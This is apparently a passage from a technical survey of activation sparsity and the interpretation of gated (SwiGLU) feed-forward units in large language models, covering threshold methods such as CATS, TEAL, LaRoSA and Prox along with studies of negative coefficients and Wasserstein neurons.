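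Instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, also changed the critical sparsity of coefficients. It rose from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B and from 52% to 62% in Llama 3.1 8B, but fell in four of the six Qwen models. Sparsity generally varied by task, but in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average within each layer was nearly the same on every test. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that differences between tasks average out over the model's 128 experts per layer.

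### Thousands of active slots

A SwiGLU layer can do without many of its slots on any one token, which favors the memory reading. But at critical sparsity, Llama 3.1 8B still has about 6,900 active units in each layer, compared with 83 nonzero units in T5-Base and at most 2,050 in the model that Geva and colleagues studied. That is too many slots to read through to explain one token, and a description of the top 20 would leave out most of what the layer needs to keep its accuracy.

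In ordinary SwiGLU models, the gate vector is a poor substitute for the single key of a ReLU unit, because a weak gate match with a large up value can produce a larger activation than a strong match with a small up value. Sorting texts by gate value alone would therefore miss some of the tokens on which a unit's output is largest.

"Active" is also a looser term for gated units than for ReLU units, which are either on or off for a given token regardless of the task being tested. A SwiGLU unit with a middling coefficient may be dispensable for a question about physical common sense but necessary for one about an ambiguous pronoun, so a list of active units needs to specify the task and tolerance used to produce it.

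## Zeroing small values by threshold (2024 to 2026)

Most of the measurements in the last section came from models that computed every unit and then discarded some. To make an ordinary SwiGLU model faster, a program has to find the small values early enough to skip the associated computation. The simplest methods need no training. Developers run the model on sample text, record the values at some point in each layer, and choose a cutoff that a given share of them fall below. The program then treats values below the cutoff as zero.

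Zeroing small values saves time mainly by reducing the number of weights the chip has to fetch from memory. When a model generates text for a single user, the chip spends longer fetching weights than multiplying them. If a unit's gate output is treated as zero, the chip doesn't need to fetch that unit's up vector or value vector.

### Working out one cutoff

Suppose the sample contains ten gate outputs from one layer: 2.10, 0.60, −0.25, −0.20, 0.13, −0.11, −0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01. To reach 70% sparsity, we need a cutoff above seven of the ten absolute values. The seventh smallest is 0.20 and the eighth is 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.22 works. It keeps 2.10, 0.60 and −0.25 and zeroes the other seven.

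The cutoff then stays fixed. On a new token, the gate outputs might be 0.90, 0.30, −0.27, 0.24, −0.15, −0.10, 0.07, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Only six of these are smaller than 0.22 in magnitude, so the sparsity on this token is 60%. A fixed cutoff sets the average sparsity over text like the sample, but the sparsity still varies from token to token.

### CATS and the gate output

*CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied this procedure to the gate output, SiLU(gate value). On 500 samples of web text, most of these values were close to zero in the first, middle and last layers of Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B. Each layer gets its own cutoff, which the paper reports is typically about 0.15 for 70% sparsity.

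As the gate value decreases, SiLU dips below zero and then rises back toward it, so a cutoff of 0.15 on the magnitude of its output keeps units with gate values above about 0.27 or between about −2.9 and −0.37. The cutoff keeps a unit with a gate value of −1 but drops units with gate values of 0.1 or −5. ReLU would keep the unit at 0.1 and zero the one at −1, even though the unit at −1 has the larger SiLU output in magnitude.

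The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of reasoning and reading, in percent, with no training after the change.

| Model | Original | CATS, 50% | CATS, 70% | CATS, 90% | SiLU swapped for ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.9 | 64.3 | 61.4 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.7 | 68.1 | 66.2 | 48.1 | 33.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.9 | 68.9 | 67.1 | 43.7 | 32.3 |

The last column shows how much the ReLU conversions depended on retraining. CATS does much better without retraining, partly because it leaves the surviving gate outputs unchanged. Fine-tuning 1% of the parameters for 500 steps helped further, and the 70% versions then performed comparably to the originals.

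At 70% sparsity, Llama 2 7B lost about 7% of its accuracy under CATS. In *ReLU² Wins*, it lost about 1% at the same sparsity when the researchers ranked units by the length of their whole contribution. The two studies used different tests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the gate output is a poor guide to which units matter.

CATS has to compute every gate value before it can skip anything, so at 50% sparsity the layer still does two-thirds of its arithmetic. With custom code for the chip, Llama 2 7B generated text about 18% faster at this sparsity, and Mistral-7B about 21% faster.

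### TEAL and the inputs of every matrix

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) extended thresholds to the whole model. Its method, TEAL, zeroes small entries in the input to each of the seven weight matrices in a transformer layer, four of which belong to attention. In the feed-forward layer, it zeroes small entries of the input x before the gate and up matrices, and small coefficients before they multiply the value vectors. Zeroing a coefficient removes its unit's contribution to the output. When TEAL zeroes an entry of x, every unit still runs, but without that dimension of the input.

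Liu and colleagues plotted these values for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama 3 8B. The distributions had a single peak at zero, and some had long tails with a few extreme values. As in Qwen3-8B, the input x looked roughly Gaussian and the coefficients roughly Laplacian. Liu and colleagues did not claim to know why, but they noted that multiplying a random Gaussian vector by an independent random Gaussian matrix gives a kind of Laplace distribution, although the weights and activations of a trained model are not independent.

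For a Laplace distribution, the cutoff has a simple formula. If the average absolute value is b, the cutoff that removes a share p of the values is

t = −b × ln(1 − p)

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.069 for 50% sparsity, 0.120 for 70% and 0.230 for 90%.

Liu and colleagues also worked out the damage for Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian weights. If t is now the cutoff in standard deviations and φ is the Gaussian density, the error in a matrix's output, relative to the output's length, is

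√(p − 2tφ(t))

This gives an error of 9% at 25% sparsity, 19% at 40%, 27% at 50% and 47% at 70%. Removing entries at random would give an error of √p, which is 71% at 50% sparsity. Removing the smallest values therefore causes much less error than removing entries at random, but the error still grows quickly with sparsity.

TEAL varies sparsity across matrices because some tolerate zeros better than others. A search starts with no zeros and tries a small increase in the sparsity of each matrix in turn. It keeps the increase that changes the transformer layer's output least, then repeats until the layer reaches its target sparsity. For Llama 3 8B, this took less than an hour on one chip. In every layer of Llama 3 70B at 50% sparsity, the search assigned the most zeros to the coefficients, fewer to the gate matrix's input and the fewest to the up matrix's input. Liu and colleagues suggest that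 the gate matrix tolerates errors better than the up matrix because SiLU shrinks negative values. An error in the up value passes directly into the coefficient.

The next table gives average scores on six tests. The percentages refer to the seven matrices together, not to the feed-forward units.

| Model | Original | CATS, 25% | TEAL, 25% | TEAL, 40% | TEAL, 50% | TEAL, 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
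| Llama 2 7B | 56.5 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.7 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.4 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.0 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.5 | 64.2 | 58.9 |

This comparison puts CATS at a disadvantage because CATS zeroes nothing in attention. It had to skip 46% of the feed-forward units in Llama 3 8B and 56% in Llama 2 7B to reach 25% sparsity over the whole model. Reaching 40% in Llama 2 7B required skipping 90% of them, and the model's performance collapsed.

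At 50% sparsity, Llama 3 8B lost 4.7 points and Llama 2 7B lost 2.2. This again fits the trend in *Sparsing Law* that models become denser with more training. At that sparsity, TEAL generated text up to 1.80 times as fast as the original on Nvidia A6000 chips and up to 1.45 times as fast on A100 chips.

The gains shrink when a chip processes several users' texts at once, because it can skip a weight only if the coefficient that multiplies it is zero for every text in the batch. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, TEAL zeroed about 60% of the coefficients for a single text. With four texts, it could zero only about 38% for the same error. We would expect this if different texts use different units.

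### A small gate output can meet a large up value

CATS ranks units by gate output alone, so it can drop a unit whose large up value makes up for a weak gate, as in the last section's example.

In layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues compared two ways to reduce computation in the up matrix. One skipped the up values of units with small gate outputs, as CATS does. The other zeroed small entries of x before the up matrix, as TEAL does. Skipping by gate output caused a larger error in the coefficients at every level of sparsity. Their explanation is that the gate output carries no information about the size of the up value and that SiLU does not bring weak gates all the way to zero.

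The COUNTDOWN method selects units by up value instead, so it can make the opposite mistake, keeping a unit with a large up value and a nearly closed gate. Even so, *Prox* reports that COUNTDOWN scored higher than CATS on all ten models with half of the feed-forward work removed.

Choosing units by the coefficient itself would avoid both kinds of mistake, but computing it requires both the gate value and the up value, which take two-thirds of the layer's work. *First Activations Matter* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that this approach saves little time. When generating 1,024 tokens from a 1,024-token prompt, Llama 2 7B took 80.3 seconds with all its units and 78.9 seconds when it computed both values and then dropped the small contributions.

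Ma and colleagues' own program measures the units' contributions while the model reads the prompt, keeps about half of the units in each layer, and uses the same ones for the whole answer. This cut the time to 66.3 seconds, and the model's scores on nine tests fell by at most one point. They conclude that which units are active depends more on the preceding text than on the current token. The speed test is consistent with that, since a unit that responds to a topic would stay useful throughout a passage about it. But half of the units could include most of what any later token needs.

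### Rotating the activations first

In *La RoSA*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticized fixed cutoffs because the values vary so much between tokens. In one attention layer of Llama 3 8B, a cutoff meant to remove 40% of the values removed more than half of the values for many tokens. The mismatch was worst at the start of a text. (TEAL's accuracy tests had excluded the first tokens from zeroing because errors there did much more harm.) *La RoSA* replaced the cutoff with a top-k rule, which keeps the same number of entries for every token.

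LaRoSA rotates a layer's input vectors before zeroing their small entries. For example, zeroing the smaller entry of (3, 2.6) removes 43% of the vector's sum of squares. If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, so that one points along the diagonal, the same vector becomes (3.96, −0.28), and zeroing the smaller entry removes only 0.5%. The rotation helps on most tokens if most of the layer's inputs lie near that diagonal. LaRoSA chooses the axes for each layer with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the recorded inputs vary most. It folds most of the rotation into the weight matrices in advance, so the rotation adds little computation when the model runs.

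| Llama 3 8B | Original | 40% sparsity | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAL, perplexity | 6.13 | 6.83 | 7.56 | 9.19 |
| LaRoSA, perplexity | 6.13 | 6.60 | 7.22 | 8.57 |

The rotation's contribution varied by model. In Llama 2 7B at 50% sparsity, perplexity was 6.80 with TEAL, 6.25 after switching to top-k, 6.02 after also tuning how many zeros each input received, and 5.87 after adding the rotation. Most of the improvement therefore came from the changes made before the rotation. In Llama 3 8B, top-k with tuning gave a perplexity of 7.71, slightly worse than TEAL, so the whole gain came from the rotation.

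Ordinary tests may understate how much these methods reduce accuracy. On seven tests of knowledge and common sense, Llama 3 8B fell from 70.1% to 67.2% at 50% sparsity. A version trained for long step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama3-8B, fell from 87.6% to 78.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Small errors can build up more over longer answers, although the tasks also differ in other ways. At 50% sparsity, LaRoSA made Llama 3 8B run about 1.3 times as fast on an A100.

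Sparsity in a rotated vector is the wrong kind of evidence for the memory reading. Suppose two units have coefficients 3 and 2.6. Both are firing strongly, yet the rotated vector has only one large entry. That entry describes a mixture of the two units and has no gate vector or value vector of its own. In a real layer, each rotated entry could mix thousands of units, so counting the large ones would not show how many slots were in use.

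LaRoSA rotates only the inputs to attention and to the feed-forward layer, and zeroes the coefficients in the usual way, without rotating them. The layer forms each coefficient by multiplying a unit's gate output by its up value, so a rotation of the coefficients can't be folded into the gate and up matrices. The entries of the inputs don't correspond to units, even before rotation, so LaRoSA's figures for the whole model combine sparsity among units with sparsity along other axes.

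### Estimating the coefficient cheaply

*Prox* returns to the coefficients and uses a more efficient, two-stage method to find the large ones. First, the program zeroes small entries of x and multiplies the rest by compressed copies of the gate and up matrices, which store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This gives a rough estimate of every coefficient. The program then uses the original weights to compute the exact values for the units whose estimates exceed a cutoff.

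The estimates can be quite inaccurate and still lead to the right units being selected. If two coefficients are 3 and 0.2 and their estimates are 2.1 and 0.4, a cutoff of 1 still selects the right unit. Two units keep their order whenever their coefficients differ by more than the two errors combined, so the mistakes mostly involve units close to the cutoff. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the units selected using the estimates and those selected using the exact coefficients overlapped by about 82%.

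*Prox* includes the work of estimation in its calculation of savings. To save 70% of the feed-forward work, the program uses only 30% of the entries of x in the first stage and skips 76.7% of the units in the second. CATS and COUNTDOWN must skip 75% of the units to save 50% of the work, and 90% to save 60%. The table gives average scores on six tests by the share of feed-forward work saved. The original models scored 76.1 (Qwen3-8B) and 70.1 (Llama 3 8B).

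| Method | Qwen3-8B, 50% | Qwen3-8B, 60% | Qwen3-8B, 70% | Llama 3 8B, 50% | Llama 3 8B, 60% | Llama 3 8B, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | 49.9 | 27.6 | – | 44.1 | 26.7 | – |
| COUNTDOWN | 71.4 | 56.8 | – | 61.3 | 44.2 | – |
| TEAL | 73.4 | 71.4 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| Prox | 74.6 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 67.2 | 63.4 |

At 40% sparsity, TEAL did as well as Prox or slightly better on several models. At 60% and 70%, Prox did better on all ten. At those two levels, Prox also generated text 1.51 to 1.99 times as fast as the original models on an A6000, but needed about 12% more memory to store the compressed weights.

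The estimates were accurate enough to choose the units but not to replace their coefficients. In a control where the program skipped the exact computation and used the estimates as the coefficients, the score of Qwen3-8B at 70% fell from 68.6 to 44.3.

*Prox* also disagrees with *La RoSA* about fixed cutoffs. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, fixed cutoffs beat a top-k rule in all eight comparisons, by 1.8 points on average, probably because tokens need different numbers of units and top-k runs the same number for every token. With a fixed cutoff, the share of units that ran in a layer went from about 19% for tokens at the 10th percentile to 36% for those at the 90th. The way the cutoffs were set may also matter. *Prox* calibrated the layers in order, with the earlier layers already sparse, so each cutoff accounted for the errors that those layers would introduce in use.

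### Training the gate to choose

Yin and Li removed the mismatch by training all the model's weights on ordinary text with their method, SGA-Sparse, in place. For each token, SGA-Sparse keeps the units in each layer whose gate outputs have the largest absolute values and drops the rest. A dropped unit isn't trained on that token, but it can still be selected and trained on later ones. The activation function remains SiLU.

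As the previous section described, selecting units by the gate at high sparsity was at first worse than selecting them by the up value, but became better after several billion tokens. Yin and Li hypothesize that the gate is better suited to selection because SiLU has a lower bound, whereas an up value used for selection would also have to set the size of the selected units' output. The gate also outperformed the up value in Qwen-3.5-4B, by 0.9 points at 75% sparsity and 1.3 points at 85%.

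These are the average scores on eight tests after about 30 billion tokens of training. The percentages for CATS and SGA-Sparse are shares of units.

| Model | Original | CATS, 75% | TEAL, 75% | SGA-Sparse, 75% | SGA-Sparse, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.9 | 39.7 | 42.8 | 54.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.6 | 43.0 | 49.4 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 66.0 | 65.0 |

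These scores probably understate the harm from sparsity, because the original models did not get the extra training, which seems to have helped on some tests. The 1B model's score on a set of easy science questions rose from 60.4 to 67.4 even though it was using only a quarter of its units. The 8B model's perplexity on Wikipedia text worsened from 6.2 to 7.9 at 75% sparsity and to 8.1 at 85%, although some of that rise could come from training on a different kind of text. A dense model given the same 30 billion tokens of training would show how much of each change sparsity caused.

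The comparison with ReLU conversion is fairer because both methods used 20 billion tokens. At 85% sparsity, the 3B model scored 60.8 with SGA-Sparse and 59.8 with ReLU.

At 85% sparsity, the trained Llama 3.1 8B uses about 2,150 of its 14,336 units per layer on each token, compared with about 6,900 at its critical sparsity without training. The trained model is closer to having a single key because the gate alone determines whether a unit writes anything, though the up value still sets the direction and much of the strength. The 30 billion tokens of training may have changed the units' roles, so a label found in the sparse model needs checking before anyone applies it to the original Llama.

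### What a cutoff does to the sign

Once a program zeroes the small coefficients, the remaining active units account for all of the modified layer's output, but they only approximate the output of the original layer. Thresholding therefore makes it accurate again to say that only some of the units fire in the modified layer, though in most of these models thousands still do.

Like the top-p rule, a cutoff ignores signs, so it does not restore units that can only add. Units with large negative coefficients still subtract their value vectors, whereas dReLU would have set those coefficients to zero. Selecting by gate output also leaves some units subtracting, because the up value can make the coefficient negative. If the coefficients follow the symmetric Laplace curve that fits the histograms, half of those kept are negative, however high the cutoff.

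The histograms can't show whether individual units use both signs, because each histogram pools the coefficients of thousands of units, and the sign of any unit is only a convention. If every unit in a layer only added or only subtracted, with about as many of each kind, the pooled histogram could be as symmetric as if every unit did both. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at the positive and negative coefficients of one unit at a time.

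## What negative values do (2025 to 2026)

In a SwiGLU layer, "negative" can describe a unit's coefficient or its gate value. A unit with a negative coefficient subtracts its value vector from the residual stream. A unit with a negative gate value is mostly shut off, but it still contributes a small amount because SiLU dips below zero for negative inputs. Either can occur without the other, because the sign of the coefficient also depends on the up value. Replacing SiLU with ReLU removes these small contributions but leaves large negative coefficients in place.

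### Comparing what a unit reads and writes

A unit reads the residual stream through its gate and up vectors and writes to it through its value vector. Using only the weights, Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosine between each pair of these three vectors for each unit. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

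Flipping the signs of both the up and value vectors doesn't change the unit's output or the cosine between the two vectors, but it reverses the sign of their cosines with the gate vector. Gerstner and Schütze therefore sorted units by the signed up–value cosine and the absolute value of the gate–value cosine. They used 0.5 as the cutoff for similarity, which gives six classes. We calculated the last column from their counts for OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data.

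| Class | Up–value cosine | Gate–value cosine, ignoring sign | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

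A cutoff of 0.5 is lenient in that it allows an angle of 60 degrees between "similar" vectors, but chance would almost never produce a cosine that large. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, like OLMo-7B's, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.016. The 45% of units outside the orthogonal class therefore write partly along a direction that they read, and this must be a result of training. Many units inside the orthogonal class do the same more weakly, and Gerstner and Schütze's plots of the cosines show no cluster of units around zero.

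The pattern changed with depth in the same way in all 12 models studied, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The median up–value cosine was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all units wrote along a direction that they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment units. Proportional change and depletion units were more common in the last few layers. Older models without gates seem to have the reverse order, since earlier studies of GPT-2 and OPT found that the units that remove what they detect are mostly in the early layers.

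Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment units in the early layers add related facts to a concept, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland. One such unit in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Massachusetts", and its weight vectors correspond to "Massachusetts" and "Boston". Their suggestion is a reasonable guess based on a handful of examples. The obvious test is to remove these units and check whether the model loses the facts, which they left for later work.

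### Strengthening either sign

In a conditional enrichment unit, the up and value vectors point in similar directions, and the gate vector points in a different one. In the extreme case, the up and value vectors are both (1, 0) and the gate vector is (0, 1). The first entry of the input then measures how much of the up and value vectors' shared direction is present, and the second entry opens or closes the gate. The table ignores the rescaling around each layer.

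| Input | Gate value | Up value | Coefficient | Residual stream afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 3 | 2 | 5.72 | (7.72, 3) |
| (−2, 3) | 3 | −2 | −5.72 | (−7.72, 3) |
| (2, −1) | −1 | 2 | −0.54 | (1.46, −1) |
| (−2, −1) | −1 | −2 | 0.54 | (−1.46, −1) |

When the gate is open, the unit makes a positive first entry more positive and a negative one more negative. The negative coefficient in the second row strengthens the opposite direction, which was already there, rather than suppressing something the unit would otherwise store. When the gate is closed, the leak shrinks the entry by 27%, whatever its sign. A conditional depletion unit does the reverse, weakening its direction when the gate is open and slightly strengthening it when the gate is closed.

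This behavior fits the memory reading poorly, because an amplifier does not need to store anything. But Gerstner and Schütze found almost no units with an up–value cosine close to 1, as a pure amplifier would have. One conditional enrichment unit they examined, unit 28.9766, has a cosine of 0.60, so only 36% of its value vector's squared length lies along its up vector. The rest is orthogonal to the up vector and could store content such as a link from Ireland to Dublin.

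It is also unclear what the negative side of a direction represents. If a direction represents an expectation that the next word is "review", its opposite might represent evidence against "review", or nothing in particular. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so their directions overlap, and unrelated text can push the residual stream toward "minus review" by accident. The weights show that the unit would strengthen that push, but not whether the model benefits.

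### Double checking

The gate and up vectors of most units are close to perpendicular, which would suggest that they detect unrelated things. Gerstner and Schütze found several units where both vectors instead correspond to the same concept, which they call double checking.

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) is the direction for a word, either vector can detect that word. A unit whose gate and up vectors are both (1, 0) responds strongly and positively to any input far enough in that direction, including (3, −3). A unit with gate vector (1, 0) and up vector (0, 1) responds strongly and positively only when both entries are positive, so it responds this way to (3, 3) but not to (3, −3).

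For example, OLMo-7B's unit 29.4180 (unit 4180 in layer 29, counting layers from zero) has gate and up vectors with a cosine of −0.03, yet both vectors correspond to words such as "here" and "therein". The unit responded most strongly to "here or", and it promotes "there".

Double checking makes positive responses more selective, but it does so by turning some of them into negative responses. On (3, −3), the unit with perpendicular vectors has an open gate and a negative up value, so its coefficient is −8.57, as large in magnitude as the positive one for (3, 3). A unit can therefore have strong negative coefficients even when there is no second pattern for them to represent.

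Gerstner and Schütze studied six units in detail, one from each class. They searched about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text for the most extreme coefficients. Most of the six units had one dominant side.

| Unit | Class | Main word | Highest coefficient | Lowest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | Enrichment | review | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 28.9766 | Conditional enrichment | well | 18.63 | −3.66 |
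| 29.10900 | Conditional depletion | these | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 29.4180 | Orthogonal output | there | 14.41 | −2.31 |
| 30.10972 | Proportional change | when | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| 31.9634 | Depletion | again | 3.48 | −5.12 |

In four of the six units, the highest coefficient was five to six times the magnitude of the lowest. The larger side was also often easier to interpret. The "when" unit promotes its word with a negative coefficient, but that sign is arbitrary. Flipping the signs of its up and value vectors would make it look like the others, with a strong positive side and a weaker negative one.

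Gerstner and Schütze's selection method probably made this result more likely. They considered only units whose value vectors strongly promote or suppress a small set of words in one direction, then took the clearest cases, which left six units from the last four layers. A unit with one set of words on its positive side and another on its negative side would have been much less likely to qualify.

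### Unit 31.9634

The "again" unit is the best documented case of a leak with a readable function. It is in the last layer of OLMo-7B, so its value vector acts almost directly on the scores of the next token. The value vector points toward "again", while the gate and up vectors point away from it. (These are the signs used in GLUScope, the tool described below. The 2025 study flips the up and value vectors, which makes no difference to the unit's behavior.)

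The gate is open and the up value is negative on 67.7% of tokens. The gate and up vectors have a cosine of 0.72, so if inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the gate and up values would have opposite signs, in either combination, on only about 25% of tokens. Even a detailed look at a unit's weights can therefore give the wrong idea of how the unit behaves on real text.

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to show that behavior. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and counted how often each of the four sign combinations occurred in each unit. For each combination, the tool also displays the 16 texts with the strongest values. This is what they found for unit 31.9634.

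| Gate value | Up value | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | part of the remaining 15% | raises it | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers it | next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | positive | part of the remaining 15% | lowers it slightly | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | raises it slightly | next word is often "again", as after "once" |

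In the last row, the unit's effect is easiest to interpret even though its gate is closed. When the text makes "again" likely, the residual stream already points toward "again". The gate and up vectors both point away from it, so both values are negative. SiLU turns the gate value into a small negative number, and multiplying that by the negative up value gives a positive product. The unit therefore adds a little more of the "again" direction to the residual stream.

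The shape of SiLU limits this boost to cases where "again" is only moderately present. For simplicity, suppose the gate and up values are both −s, where s is the strength of "again" in the input. The coefficient is then s²σ(−s).

| Strength of "again" (s) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

The boost grows until s is a little above 2 and then fades, because a strongly negative gate value shuts the unit off. So the unit boosts "again" when it is a plausible candidate and has little effect when it is already the clear top candidate. This matches Gerstner and Schütze's observation that "again" was already weakly present in these cases.

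The usual way of interpreting a unit would miss all of this. Geva and colleagues read the 25 texts with the highest coefficients, which for this unit would be texts with an open gate and a positive up value, whose coefficients reach 3.48. A list of the most negative coefficients would show the "meanwhile" texts, which go down to −5.12. Neither list would include "once again", because the coefficient never exceeds 1.58 when both values are negative. Sorting by gate value would be even worse, since the gate values in question are below zero.

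Small coefficients of this kind can come from a strong up-vector response that the gate has scaled down. SiLU's output is never below −0.28, so a coefficient of 1.58 with a closed gate requires an up value of −5.7 or lower.

This combination of signs occurs on 17.3% of tokens, but "again" is a plausible next word on far fewer tokens in ordinary text. On 20 million tokens, 17.3% is about 3.5 million cases, and the pattern describes only the strongest few. Gerstner and Schütze also did not remove the unit to measure how much the probability of "again" would change. The example shows that a leak can have a consistent, readable effect, but it is a single unit, and their activation data cover only one model.

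### Clamping closed gates

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested what negative gate values do by removing them only in a small group of neurons called Wasserstein neurons, which Sawmya and colleagues had identified earlier. A pre-activation is the input to an activation function, which in a gated model is the gate value.

Wasserstein neurons are named after the distance used to identify them. Researchers run a model on Wikipedia text, collect each unit's gate values, and rescale these to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then measure the Wasserstein distance between the rescaled values and a standard bell curve, which is the average distance the values would have to move to form that curve. A unit with perfectly bell-shaped gate values has a distance of 0, and one whose values were half −1 and half 1 would have a distance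 of about 0.54. The units with the greatest distances are the Wasserstein neurons. In SiLU and GELU models, their gate values differ from the bell curve mostly on the negative side.

These units also tend to give very different gate values to similar inputs. Kong and colleagues found that, in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, most of the top 1% of units by Wasserstein distance were also in the top 1% by how far apart they place similar inputs.

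The intervention replaces negative gate values with zero before SiLU. It leaves positive gate values unchanged, whatever the sign of the up value, so it tests the effect of leaks (SiLU's small negative outputs for negative gate values), not of negative coefficients in general. Clamping 2% of the units in every layer doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen3-8B. Clamping the same number of random units affected perplexity far less.

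A higher perplexity could mean the model had become worse at everything, so for comparison, Kong and colleagues clamped the units with the most bell-shaped gate values until perplexity rose as much as it did with 1% of Wasserstein neurons. They had to clamp 40% of units in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. They then tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two sets of sentence pairs with one grammatical sentence each. The score is the percentage of pairs where the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would give a score of 50. The "other tests" rows are our averages of their results on eight tests of science, reading, common sense and truthfulness.

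| Model and test | Original | 1% Wasserstein neurons clamped | Same perplexity, bell-shaped units clamped | 1% random units clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama, other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral, other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
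| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen, other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

The effect was large in Llama and Mistral. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons, about 143 of the 14,336 units in each layer of Llama, brought its TSE grammar score close to chance, while its scores on other tests fell by only about 4 points. Clamping 40% of the units in the comparison group harmed scores on the other tests but left grammar intact. Kong and colleagues had selected the Wasserstein neurons by the shape of their gate values, without reference to grammar, so the selection did not guarantee this result.

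The results for Qwen are much less clear. The Wasserstein neurons still mattered more for grammar than the comparison group, but by only 0.7 points on BLiMP and 3.8 on TSE. On the other tests, clamping them did slightly more harm than clamping the comparison group, the reverse of what would be expected from the Llama and Mistral results.

Compared with the control, the clamp made Llama worse at predicting punctuation and function words (determiners, auxiliary verbs and particles), but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The damage was concentrated in the early layers. Clamping Wasserstein neurons in only the first four layers raised errors by 20% on sentences with words like "any" and "ever", which need a negative or similar context.

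### How a closed gate can carry information

Kong and colleagues propose that Wasserstein neurons separate similar inputs by giving them different negative values. Their example is unit 5176 in the second layer of Pythia 1.4B, an ungated GELU model. Among 1,000 random pairs of tokens, they looked for those with similar inputs but values far apart in that unit. In eight of the top ten pairs, both values were negative. One pair was the preposition "for" and the determiner "the".

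In a SwiGLU unit, SiLU maps two tokens' gate values of −1 and −5 to −0.27 and −0.03. If both tokens have an up value of 5, their coefficients are −1.34 and −0.17, so later layers can tell them apart. A ReLU gate would remove this difference by giving zero for both.

The evidence for this mechanism is stronger in Pythia than in the gated models. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the widely separated pairs had one positive and one negative value, and fewer had two negative values. The clamp did more harm in layers with more of these pairs, but Kong and colleagues point out that the clamp itself could cause that correlation. Setting negative values to zero merges a pair of negative values completely, while a pair with one positive value stays apart.

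They also reversed the sign of SiLU's output for negative gate values instead of setting it to zero. Doing this in the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. It is unsurprising that this does more harm than zeroing, because changing −0.28 to 0.28 is twice as large a change as setting it to zero. But an increase of this size shows that the model depends on the sign of these outputs as well as their magnitude.

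Removing the negative gate outputs of the same units did harm, but removing the positive ones did more harm.

### The leaks of a whole layer

Wasserstein neurons are a small and unusual group. Clamping a random 1% of units barely affected any of the three models, so a typical unit's leak has little effect by itself. The leaks of all units together have a larger effect, which Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured in *Closed Gates Leak* across ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters.

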